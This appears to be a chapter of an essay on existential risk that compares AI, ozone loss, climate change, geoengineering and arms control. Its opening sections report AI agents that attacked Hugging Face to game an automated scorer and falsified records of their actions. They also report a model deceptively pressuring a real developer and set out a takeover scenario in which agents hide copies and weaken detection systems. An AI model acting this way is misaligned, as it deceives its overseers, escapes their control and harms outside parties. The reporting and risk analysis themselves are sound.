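In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It started tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Flaws in the test made some of their tasks impossible.

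About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One agent became a coordinator and handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

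The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, which they expected to check how they had obtained their answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never included that check. Early reports suggested that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task within hours, without doing the work.

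This is strong evidence for the second step of the argument, that a system's goals can differ from what its makers meant. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks, but they pursued a passing score. The impossible and very hard tasks seem to have made this worse. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment, so better instructions might not have prevented it.

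The evidence for the third step is more mixed. The agents sought more access and more allies because these helped them get a high score. But some ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which an agent with a strong drive to keep running would not have done. This is compatible with the original argument, in which survival matters only as a means to a goal, because these agents gave up their runs for a goal they shared with the others.

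The agents also tried to alter the records of their actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false entries, although these entries were small tests and easy to notice. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, because their target was the scorer. But people would have relied on the same records to find out what had happened.

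The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details from the report. The models also lacked some safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products, so the incident is weak evidence of how often those products would do the same.

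### The British test runs

Later that month, another company's model did something similar in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI ran 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges with seven models. In 10 of these runs, or 8%, agents took actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, and the other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against misuse switched off.

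AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped, according to Scientific American. Some contacted real people with harmful files. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to get a software developer to accept its code, but the developer refused. AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to. According to a technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, the attempts failed and did no known harm.

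The 8% figure is not a general rate of misbehaviour, because the agents' task was to break into computer systems, which makes this kind of action more likely, and one model was responsible for nearly all of it. But the result shows that the problem extends beyond OpenAI's models and its test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

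Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant a wish in a way that nobody wanted. The comparison fits because in both incidents people gave the agents a goal and the agents pursued it by means that no one had approved.

### Stopping the systems

People stopped the agents in both cases. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, although the activity had stretched over four days. OpenAI took much longer to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until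 20 July.

The delay is more worrying than the attack, because people won't know to switch off a system until they notice something is wrong. OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' reasoning and actions more closely and is isolating models more strictly during tests. But the incident was largely a failure of ordinary security. One commenter in an online discussion asked why OpenAI had not simply run the tests on machines that were not connected to the internet or to each other.

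Grey and Segerie warn that companies racing each other may release AI systems before testing them properly. This risk is one reason some people want governments to agree on limits.

Public opposition can slow AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations would hinder an AI system much less if it already had all the computers it needed.

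### From lost control to extinction

None of the incidents came close to killing anyone, so the argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on what more capable systems might do. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier. She was one of the investigators, but was giving her personal opinion.

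Cotra imagines agents that keep a group of copies running secretly inside an AI company. They weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit the more capable models the company builds next. As the company hands over more of its work, the agents gain control over how it develops AI. By then governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems, which would allow the agents to seize power by force. Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up the secret group within six months, though one reader pointed out that this prediction covers only the first stage, not the takeover.

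This account of how people might lose control is coherent, but "more than 50%" is an impression, not a measurement. The remaining stages may be far harder than those the agents have managed so far, because seizing a country requires soldiers or machines to obey, while cheating a scorer requires only access to computers.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each stage on the way to extinction needs its own explanation. The harm has to spread widely, efforts to stop it have to fail, and then survival and recovery have to fail too. People live in many different places and conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no probability, and they treat extinction, permanent collapse and permanent loss of power as three separate outcomes. People could lose power permanently without a disaster. They could hand over one decision after another, live comfortably,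 and find that they no longer had any realistic way to take the decisions back.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at RAND considered whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or the release of gases that heat the planet. They thought a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but could not rule out extinction by the other two. Causing extinction by any of these means would be immensely difficult. An AI system would have to aim at extinction, gain control of key physical equipment, persuade or trick people into helping, and be able to keep running without them.

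A machine could cause human extinction without wanting to kill anyone. In Bostrom's example, people die because the machine uses the matter they need to live. But that machine is powerful enough to rebuild the solar system, which makes extinction easy to imagine, and we can learn little from it about what engineers might build soon.

AI systems depend on people to produce their chips and electricity, so a system that killed everyone would soon stop working unless robots could do all of that work. A system that planned ahead would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, at least until it no longer needed them. This makes a permanent loss of human control more plausible than extinction, though it would still be an existential catastrophe. The loss of control would also be harder to recognise, since nobody could be sure at the time that it was permanent.

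### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, disputes the first and third steps. He expects that language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will never reach human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In his view, people have that desire because they evolved as a social species, and engineers could build machines that pursue only the goals they are given, within fixed limits.

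LeCun may be right about language models, but the risk would then depend on whatever replaced them, and he is trying to develop an alternative himself. His second point is a good answer to the fear that AI will want to dominate people, but it is less effective against the argument here, which does not assume such a desire. OpenAI's agents attacked a company to pass a test. The two sides disagree about whether engineers can set limits that hold, and the limits in place in July 2026 did not.

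In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as slowly as electricity did, because businesses and public services take decades to reorganise around a new technology. They distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that people can limit what a system is able to do, however intelligent it is. In their view, a system that took its instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

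The events of July 2026 support part of this. The agents failed in a test rather than while running a power grid, and ordinary precautions such as proper isolation might have prevented the attack. But they reached another company's computers even though nobody had trusted them with an important job. Slow adoption by businesses gives little protection from a system that causes harm before its release. AI companies are also adopting AI much faster than most businesses, and a takeover of the kind Cotra describes would begin inside them.

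Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is that better monitoring, tighter limits on access and regular audits would help whether or not superintelligence is near. People who expect disaster mostly want these measures too, but doubt that they will be enough against a system more capable than its designers.

### An invention that may resist being stopped

Unlike the other inventions considered so far, a capable AI system could plan ways around attempts to control it. If people tried to switch it off, it might copy itself elsewhere, hide what it was doing or persuade someone to help. A safeguard that had worked before could therefore fail, even if nobody had changed it. A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, but it cannot anticipate the next one, and a strangelet or mirror bacterium would spread in the same way whether or not anyone was trying to stop it.

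The safety of an AI system is harder to test than that of a particle collider. Physicists could use the survival of distant stars as evidence that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, because the collider had no influence on those stars, but the evidence about an AI system comes largely from its own behaviour. Grey and Segerie describe the possibility of a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears to share its makers' aims during training and acts differently once it is capable enough.

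Suppose that 1% of new systems are dangerous, that safe systems always pass a test, and that the test catches 90% of dangerous ones. The chance that a system which passes is dangerous is

(0.01 × 0.1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.1%.

That is a tenfold improvement. But if every dangerous system can recognise the test and behave well until it ends, they all pass, and the chance stays at 1% despite the developer's perfect results.

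AI also has advantages that the other cases lack. Developers can run the same system thousands of times, change it and try again, and they can often read its reasoning. Less capable systems make mistakes first, so people have had a chance to learn from failures that were not catastrophic. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could study about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Cotra fears the next group of agents may leave less evidence. The agents in July were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and she thinks they could easily have done more to hide from people if that had been their aim.

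## Global warming and the ozone layer

The inventions considered so far are dangerous because of what one laboratory or company might do. Global warming and the loss of the ozone layer come from gases that refrigerators, cars and power stations release in everyday use. Governments have almost eliminated the main chemicals that destroy ozone, but after more than thirty years of climate treaties, yearly greenhouse gas emissions are still close to their highest ever.

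### From useful invention to known danger

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. In 1928 the American chemist Thomas Midgley developed a replacement, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers later also used them in air conditioners, foams and spray cans.

CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light from the Sun breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), then loses it to another free oxygen atom:

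Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂, then ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

A chlorine atom can react with ozone repeatedly and may destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) traces the idea that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone to a 1974 paper by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third, a loss that nobody had predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, in September 1987. Research aircraft were flying into the ozone hole that month and confirmed that chlorine was the cause, but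 governments signed the treaty before they knew the results.

CFCs had been a latent risk for over forty years, doing harm that people didn't know about. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, thought the world was lucky that the industry had based its products on chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. If it had used bromine, he argued, a year-round ozone hole would have opened over the whole planet during the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough chemistry to explain it.

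In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5–6°C. He expected this to take thousands of years and thought a warmer climate would be pleasant. Few scientists took the danger seriously until Charles Keeling's measurements, which began in 1958, showed that the gas was building up. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5–4.5°C of warming. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, concluded that people were probably already changing the climate.

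| Stage | Ozone layer | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| The technology comes into wide use | 1930s | Around 1800 |
| A scientist works out the possible harm | 1974 | 1896 |
| Scientists broadly establish it | 1985–88 | 1979–95 |
| Countries agree binding limits | 1987 | 1997 |
| Emissions since then | Fell steeply | Rose, and have levelled off at best |

Governments agreed to binding limits 13 years after the first warning about ozone and 101 years after the first warning about the climate. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because hardly anyone in 1896 had reason to act on Arrhenius's calculation. Governments agreed to the climate limits 18 years after the 1979 estimate. By then, both dangers had become commons risks, which people know about but do not act together to stop. The two cases differ much more in what happened after the treaties than in how long the treaties took.

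### Why each country may wait for the others

To free-ride is to leave others to pay for something from which one benefits anyway. Suppose that each of ten countries can pay 6 for a measure, such as closing some coal-fired power stations, that is worth 1 to every country, including the one that pays. If *k* other countries act, a country that also acts ends up with

*k* + 1 − 6 = *k* − 5,

while one that does nothing ends up with *k*.

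| Other countries that act | Result for a country that acts | Result for a country that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 |

Each country is better off by 5 if it does nothing, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, nobody acts and each ends up with 0, although each could have had 4. This happens even if no government is foolish or hostile, whenever the measure costs a country more than its own benefit but less than the combined benefit to all countries. In this example, the cost is 6, the country's own benefit is 1 and the combined benefit is 10.

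The countries could sign a treaty and threaten to stop acting if anyone leaves, but the threat may not be believable. If one of the ten left, the other nine would still gain 3 each by carrying on, so they would hurt themselves by stopping. The economist Scott Barrett showed in 1994 that such treaties tend to shrink until the threat becomes believable. In this example that happens at seven members, who each gain 1. If one left, the other six would only break even by carrying on, so they would lose nothing by stopping, and the seventh does better to stay.

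If the measure cost 2 instead of 6, all ten countries could gain 8 each, but by Barrett's reasoning only three would stay in the treaty. A lower cost makes cooperation more valuable, but it also makes it easier for a few members to carry on without the rest, so more countries can safely leave.

Now suppose that the measure still costs 6 but is worth 8 to every country. Each country then gains 2 by acting, however many others act, so none has a reason to wait.

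### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Barrett argued in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* that the ozone problem resembled this second game, at least for rich countries. He cited US Environmental Protection Agency estimates, in 1985 dollars, that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion. If it acted alone, it would gain $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost, mostly from avoiding deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. If other countries joined in, it would gain $3,575 billion.

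Those figures depend on how one values lives in the distant future, and they explain the treaty better than the years before it. The United States did not unilaterally abandon its remaining uses of CFCs after 1978. American manufacturers opposed further rules, partly because they could have lost sales to foreign companies. Acting alone may benefit a country but still hurt an industry with influence over its government.

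The CFC industry was small enough to deal with. DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few dozen other firms made nearly all the rest. In 1988 DuPont promised to stop making them. It expected to sell the replacements, so a ban was less of a threat to its profits. Most users could switch to other chemicals without giving up refrigerators or air conditioning. Coal, oil and gas, by contrast, still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

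The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Members agreed not to trade CFCs with them, and later not to buy products containing CFCs from them. In the first game, if nine countries act and impose a penalty of 6 on the tenth for refusing, the tenth receives 3 instead of 9, so it would do better to act and receive 4. Barrett thought this threat was believable because CFCs from outsiders would undo the members' cuts, which gave members their own reason to carry it out. A penalty from one or two countries would not have deterred anyone, so the treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

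Poorer countries had less to gain, since many had other urgent health problems and were just beginning to buy refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund to help them pay for substitutes. The fund started at $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. Such payments can leave everyone better off. If the measure in the second game were worth only 4 to a poor country, that country would lose 2 by paying 6 for it. The nine richer countries could give it 3 between them, leaving it 1 ahead, and each of them would still gain 8 from the poor country's action.

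It is hard to say which of these features mattered most, because the treaty had all of them. The trade penalties were probably essential for countries that had little to gain from the cuts themselves but, judging by Barrett's figures, not for the United States.

To estimate what the treaty prevented, Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of CFCs and similar chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. Live Science's *Climate Success Story* reports that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. In the simulation in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stays level until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubles during the northern summer at latitudes that include much of Europe and the United States.

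The simulation shows how bad the danger was, but it isn't a forecast, because governments would surely have acted as cancer rates rose and crops failed. They would still have been too late to avoid much of the damage, since the most common CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years. Ozone loss would likely have caused a global catastrophe, but an existential one was much less certain, and the simulation did not show people dying out.

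Those long lifetimes also make recovery slow. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. American government scientists now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The hole was large in 2026 because the weather systems that disturb the ring of cold polar winds, where ozone breaks down, were weaker than usual. Newman estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 10–20%) larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. The hole had been unusually small the year before, so a single year is weak evidence of the trend. Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026) reports that, according to the World Meteorological Organization,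 the ozone layer has been recovering since 2000.

The treaty also slowed global warming, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Paul Young and his colleagues estimated in 2021 that without the treaty the world could have been about 2.5°C warmer by 2100, partly because plants damaged by ultraviolet light would have absorbed less carbon. Some of the replacement chemicals also warm the climate, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase those down.

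### From Kyoto to Antalya

In the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, countries agreed to prevent dangerous warming but set no binding limits. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for industrialised countries, which were to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. President Clinton signed it in 1998, but the Senate opposed it and President Bush rejected it, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* recounts.

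By Barrett's reasoning, Kyoto was a treaty for the first game but lacked the features that might have changed that game. It had no trade penalties. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall later, plus 30%, but it could avoid this by leaving the treaty, as Canada announced in 2011 that it would. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, comparing the two treaties in 2007, cited an estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. That estimate probably understated the harm from warming, but the cost would have exceeded even ten times the estimated benefit.

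The Paris Agreement of 2015 took the opposite approach. Each country sets its own target, with no penalty for missing it. This allowed nearly every country to join, but their combined targets fell well short of the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. In its latest yearly comparison of pledges with that goal, published in October 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that a significant breach of 1.5°C is now unavoidable. The figures below come from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), except the 2015 figure, which comes from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

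| What countries do | Expected warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue as they were when they adopted the Paris Agreement | about 4°C |
| Continue their current policies | 2.8°C |
| Carry out their pledges and similar efforts afterwards | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their targets for net-zero emissions | 2.1°C |
| Follow the lowest path that UNEP still considers possible | 1.5°C, after a peak of 1.7–1.8°C |

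The lowest path would require emissions in 2035 to be 45% below those of 2025, but the pledges amount to a cut of 11–15%. The gap is 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (which counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect), according to UNEP's summary as reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). For a path that stays below 2°C, the gap is 6 billion tonnes. The lowest path also relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

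The fall from 4°C to 2.8°C is real progress, though it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the treaty. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even optimistic forecasts predicted. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016, and they reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024 (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026). But warming depends mainly on total emissions to date, so the climate keeps warming even if annual emissions stop growing.

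The United States is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement, and it has done so twice. It first left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, according to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). It is also due to leave the 1992 UN climate convention on 27 February 2027, according to a formal United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2026).

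UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries kept their pledges. The rise to 2.6°C comes partly from the American withdrawal and partly from revised estimates of past emissions. Anne Olhoff, the report's lead author, attributes about 0.1°C to the change in American policy. Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026) quotes UNEP's estimate that American policy changes will add almost 0.9 billion tonnes to emissions in 2030, about 1.5% of the present world total. The gap between what countries promise and what their policies will achieve has narrowed, but largely because UNEP no longer counts the American promise.

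The COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. The final draft accepted that warming would pass 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels, and it kept references to capturing carbon dioxide, which opponents feared would excuse further use of coal and oil (Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026)). The European Union, the United Kingdom and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the draft in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

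People disagree about who was to blame. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) points to a small group that blocked any wording on fossil fuels. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for a group that campaigns for developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for threatening to walk out over that wording when many poorer countries would have accepted the draft. Turkish officials said in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* that Saudi Arabia had accepted a mention of fossil fuels and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. All three accounts come from interested parties, and none is clearly more reliable.

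Because decisions needed consensus, failure was likely whoever was at fault. If each of 195 countries had a 1% chance of blocking a text, independently of the others, the chance that all would let it pass would be 0.99^195, or about 14%. Countries negotiate in groups, so this is only an illustration, but it helps explain why such texts are often weak. Delegates did agree on 36 narrower items, and about 80 countries signed a separate pledge to get 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035. A group of willing countries can act without everyone's consent, as the first members of the Montreal Protocol did.

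### Rivalry abroad and opposition at home

Governments answer to voters, companies and regions that gain or lose different amounts, but the game treats each country as a single person weighing one cost against one benefit. If a government would act once it was sure that all the others would, the obstacle is between countries, and a better treaty might remove it. If it still wouldn't act, the obstacle is in its domestic politics.

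Some of the disputes at Antalya were clearly between countries. Poorer countries want richer ones, which caused most of the past warming, to pay more of the cost, while any agreement that worked would reduce the income of oil and gas exporters. Trade penalties have become another source of conflict. The EU has begun to apply a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement, and developing countries complained about it in Antalya. The Montreal treaty included both trade penalties and payments to poorer members, but the EU designed its charge alone, so other countries can more easily see it as protection for European industry.

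Domestic politics explains much of the American position better than free-riding does. Congress has repealed most of the climate measures in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, and the government has moved to end limits on greenhouse gases from power stations. Coal generation rose again in 2025. Free-riding can explain why a country would refuse to pay for cleaner energy, but not why it would support coal where wind or solar power is cheaper, since coal smoke mainly harms people nearby.

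The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in 2020 that governments normally adopt or abandon climate policies mostly according to which groups are winning at home, and pay little attention to whether other countries are free-riding. No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement since January 2026, which gives their view some support. But a country can stay in the agreement at no cost while doing less about climate change. Johan Rockström, the head of a German climate institute, expects American inaction to lead other countries to do less, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

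Disputes between countries and economic interests within them can reinforce each other as obstacles to a climate treaty. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that excused developing countries from cuts or seriously harmed the American economy. Some senators may have cared about fairness between countries, while others wanted to protect coal mines and found foreign inaction a convenient argument.

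Cheaper technology could weaken the obstacle between countries. If the cost of acting in the first game fell from 6 to 0.5, each country would gain by acting alone, as with ozone. This may already have happened for solar power in sunny countries. The domestic obstacle would remain, because miners and the owners of coal-fired power stations would still lose even if their country gained overall.

### Is warming an existential risk?

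In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. He found no clear way that even very large warming could end civilisation everywhere, since some regions would still be fit for farming, but he allowed for effects that nobody yet understands. Thorstad thinks even this estimate is too high.

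The main argument for a higher figure is that scientists have studied the worst outcomes too little. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and ten colleagues, argues that there is little research on warming above 3°C relative to its likelihood. Even if countries keep their pledges, UNEP's projections imply about a one-in-three chance of warming above 2.6°C. *Climate Endgame* estimates that, with high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people could live in places with an average yearly temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now.

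Matthew Burgess and two colleagues replied that climate research already relies too much on implausibly high emissions. Both complaints can be correct. Many studies assume that the world will burn far more coal than now seems likely, but few of them examine how such heat would affect food supplies, governments and wars together. Those combined effects would decide whether civilisation survived.

Warming could become extreme if low clouds broke up. Sheets of stratocumulus cover about a fifth of the tropical and subtropical oceans and reflect sunlight. They last because their tops lose heat to the air above, which keeps the air beneath them churning and brings up moisture from the sea. More greenhouse gas reduces that heat loss. In a 2019 simulation by Tapio Schneider and two colleagues, the clouds broke up once carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 parts per million, and the Earth warmed by about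 another 8°C. The clouds returned only after the concentration had fallen far below that level.

Such a change would be extreme. If each doubling of carbon dioxide causes 3°C of warming, going from the 280 parts per million of pre-industrial times to 1,200 would cause

3 × log₂(1,200 ÷ 280) ≈ 6.3°C,

and losing the clouds would bring the total to about 14°C. But the concentration is now around 430 parts per million. At 3 more each year, slightly above the recent rate, it would take more than 250 years to reach 1,200. Schneider's team also simulated a small patch of cloud in detail and represented the rest of the atmosphere very simply, so the true threshold could be higher or lower. This is a good reason not to burn all the coal that exists. It adds little to the risk this century unless the threshold turns out to be much lower.

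Warming could also contribute to a catastrophe by making other dangers worse. Failed harvests might weaken governments, and mass migration might cause disputes between countries with nuclear weapons. Suppose that Ord is right to put the risk from all causes at one in six, and that warming raises the risk from other causes by a fiftieth, a figure invented for illustration. Warming would then add about 0.3 percentage points, three times Ord's estimate for climate change itself. A fiftieth is probably too high for AI, which makes up more than half of Ord's total and depends little on the climate.

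Evidence on war comes closest to testing whether global warming adds to existential risk. In 2019 Katharine Mach and her colleagues asked 11 experts how much climate had affected armed conflict within countries over the previous century. Their estimates ranged from 3% to 20% of the risk, and they considered poverty, weak government and past violence more important. They expected the effect to grow with further warming. These estimates cover civil wars rather than the great-power wars that might threaten everyone, so extending them to existential risk is still largely guesswork.

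Ord's low estimate therefore seems reasonable for the direct effects of warming, but too low if it is meant to include everything warming might contribute to existential risk. Neither judgement changes the case for cutting emissions very much, because 2.8°C of warming would do great harm even if it had no chance of causing extinction.

### Cooling the planet with particles

Governments that fail to cut emissions may be tempted to block some sunlight instead. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas turned into fine droplets that reflected sunlight and cooled the Earth by about half a degree the following year. Most of the droplets had gone within three years, but aircraft could maintain the effect by releasing sulphur continuously. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme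 would cost a little over $2 billion a year in its first 15 years.

At that price, dozens of countries could afford to act alone, and one that suffered badly from heat might do so. Free-riding is then less of a concern than what the economist Martin Weitzman called the free-driver problem, in which whoever wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone. Other countries might blame the programme, rightly or wrongly, for a drought or a failed monsoon. Sulphur would also help chlorine to destroy ozone. Simone Tilmes and her colleagues estimated in 2008 that a large programme could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone layer by 30 to 70 years.

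The particles would mask the warming without removing the carbon dioxide that causes it. If people kept emitting and then stopped spraying, the masked warming would appear quickly. If the particles were masking 2°C and three-quarters of it returned within ten years, the world would warm by 1.5°C in that decade, between five and six times as fast as now. Farmers and wildlife would have far less time to adjust than if the same warming had arrived gradually.

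Baum's worry about a war or pandemic stopping the flights dates back to a 2013 paper he wrote with Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra. They called the result a "double catastrophe". Humanity might recover from either disaster alone but not from both together.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine replied in 2018 that a lasting interruption is much less likely than it sounds. The particles would take months to thin out, so countries would have time to resume the programme before much warming occurred. Several countries could keep spare aircraft and supplies in different places, and any of them could afford to take over. Countries could also phase the programme out over decades. A strike, a terrorist attack or a change of government would then do little harm.

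This is a convincing answer for almost any local disaster. It is less convincing for the one that Baum and his colleagues had in mind, because a catastrophe large enough to disable every capable country would disable the spare equipment too. The programme might also have to run for a very long time, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries unless people remove it. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of at least one in 200 years would be

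1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%.

At 1 in 10,000 a year, it would be about 2%. Masking only half a degree of warming, or cutting emissions at the same time, would make an interruption much less dangerous.

Restarting the flights would also require countries to agree, or at least not to interfere. Most would probably welcome anyone who could resume them after a pandemic, but after a war, the side that blamed the programme for its droughts might shoot the aircraft down.

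## Attempts by rival states to control nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI

Rivals who negotiate over a weapon fear that the other side will keep developing it in secret and gain a decisive advantage. This fear is more urgent than the motive of a country that refuses to cut its emissions, which may only want others to pay for the cuts. In 1946 it helped to defeat a plan for international control of atomic energy. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for nearly two decades. But the United States and the Soviet Union did stop testing nuclear bombs in the air, and they later destroyed thousands of missiles under each other's supervision. By December 2026, talks on AI between the United States and China had produced plans for a warning channel but no limit on what either country may build.

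### Why rivalry makes agreement harder

Suppose two rival states can each build a new weapon or hold back. In each cell below, the first number is State A's result and the second is State B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | −10, 10 |
| A builds | 10, −10 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by building, getting 10 instead of 6 if B holds back and 2 instead of −10 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and get 2, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. Free-riding leads to a similar result, but here a state that holds back alone is also at its rival's mercy.

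Now suppose that they agree to hold back, and that inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to catch up. Both then end up in a race and get 2. A state that cheats can expect

2*d* + 10(1 − *d*) = 10 − 8*d*,

which is less than 6 if *d* is above 50%. If *d* is 75%, the table becomes

| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 6, 6 | −1, 4 |
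| A cheats | 4, −1 | 2, 2 |

Each state now prefers to keep the agreement if it expects the other to, but it still does better by cheating if it expects the other to cheat. Verification therefore makes an agreement possible, but the two sides still need some confidence in each other to start.

The more a country could gain by cheating, the better the verification must be. If a secret weapon would let its owner dominate the world, so that the gain from undetected cheating is 100 instead of 10, *d* must be above 96%. This is a serious problem for any technology where a small lead might be decisive.

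Inspectors who can find a hidden weapon may also learn other secrets, which can show an enemy where to attack. If this risk reduces the agreement's value to each state by 4, the agreement is worth no more to them than the race. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that many agreements fail for this reason.

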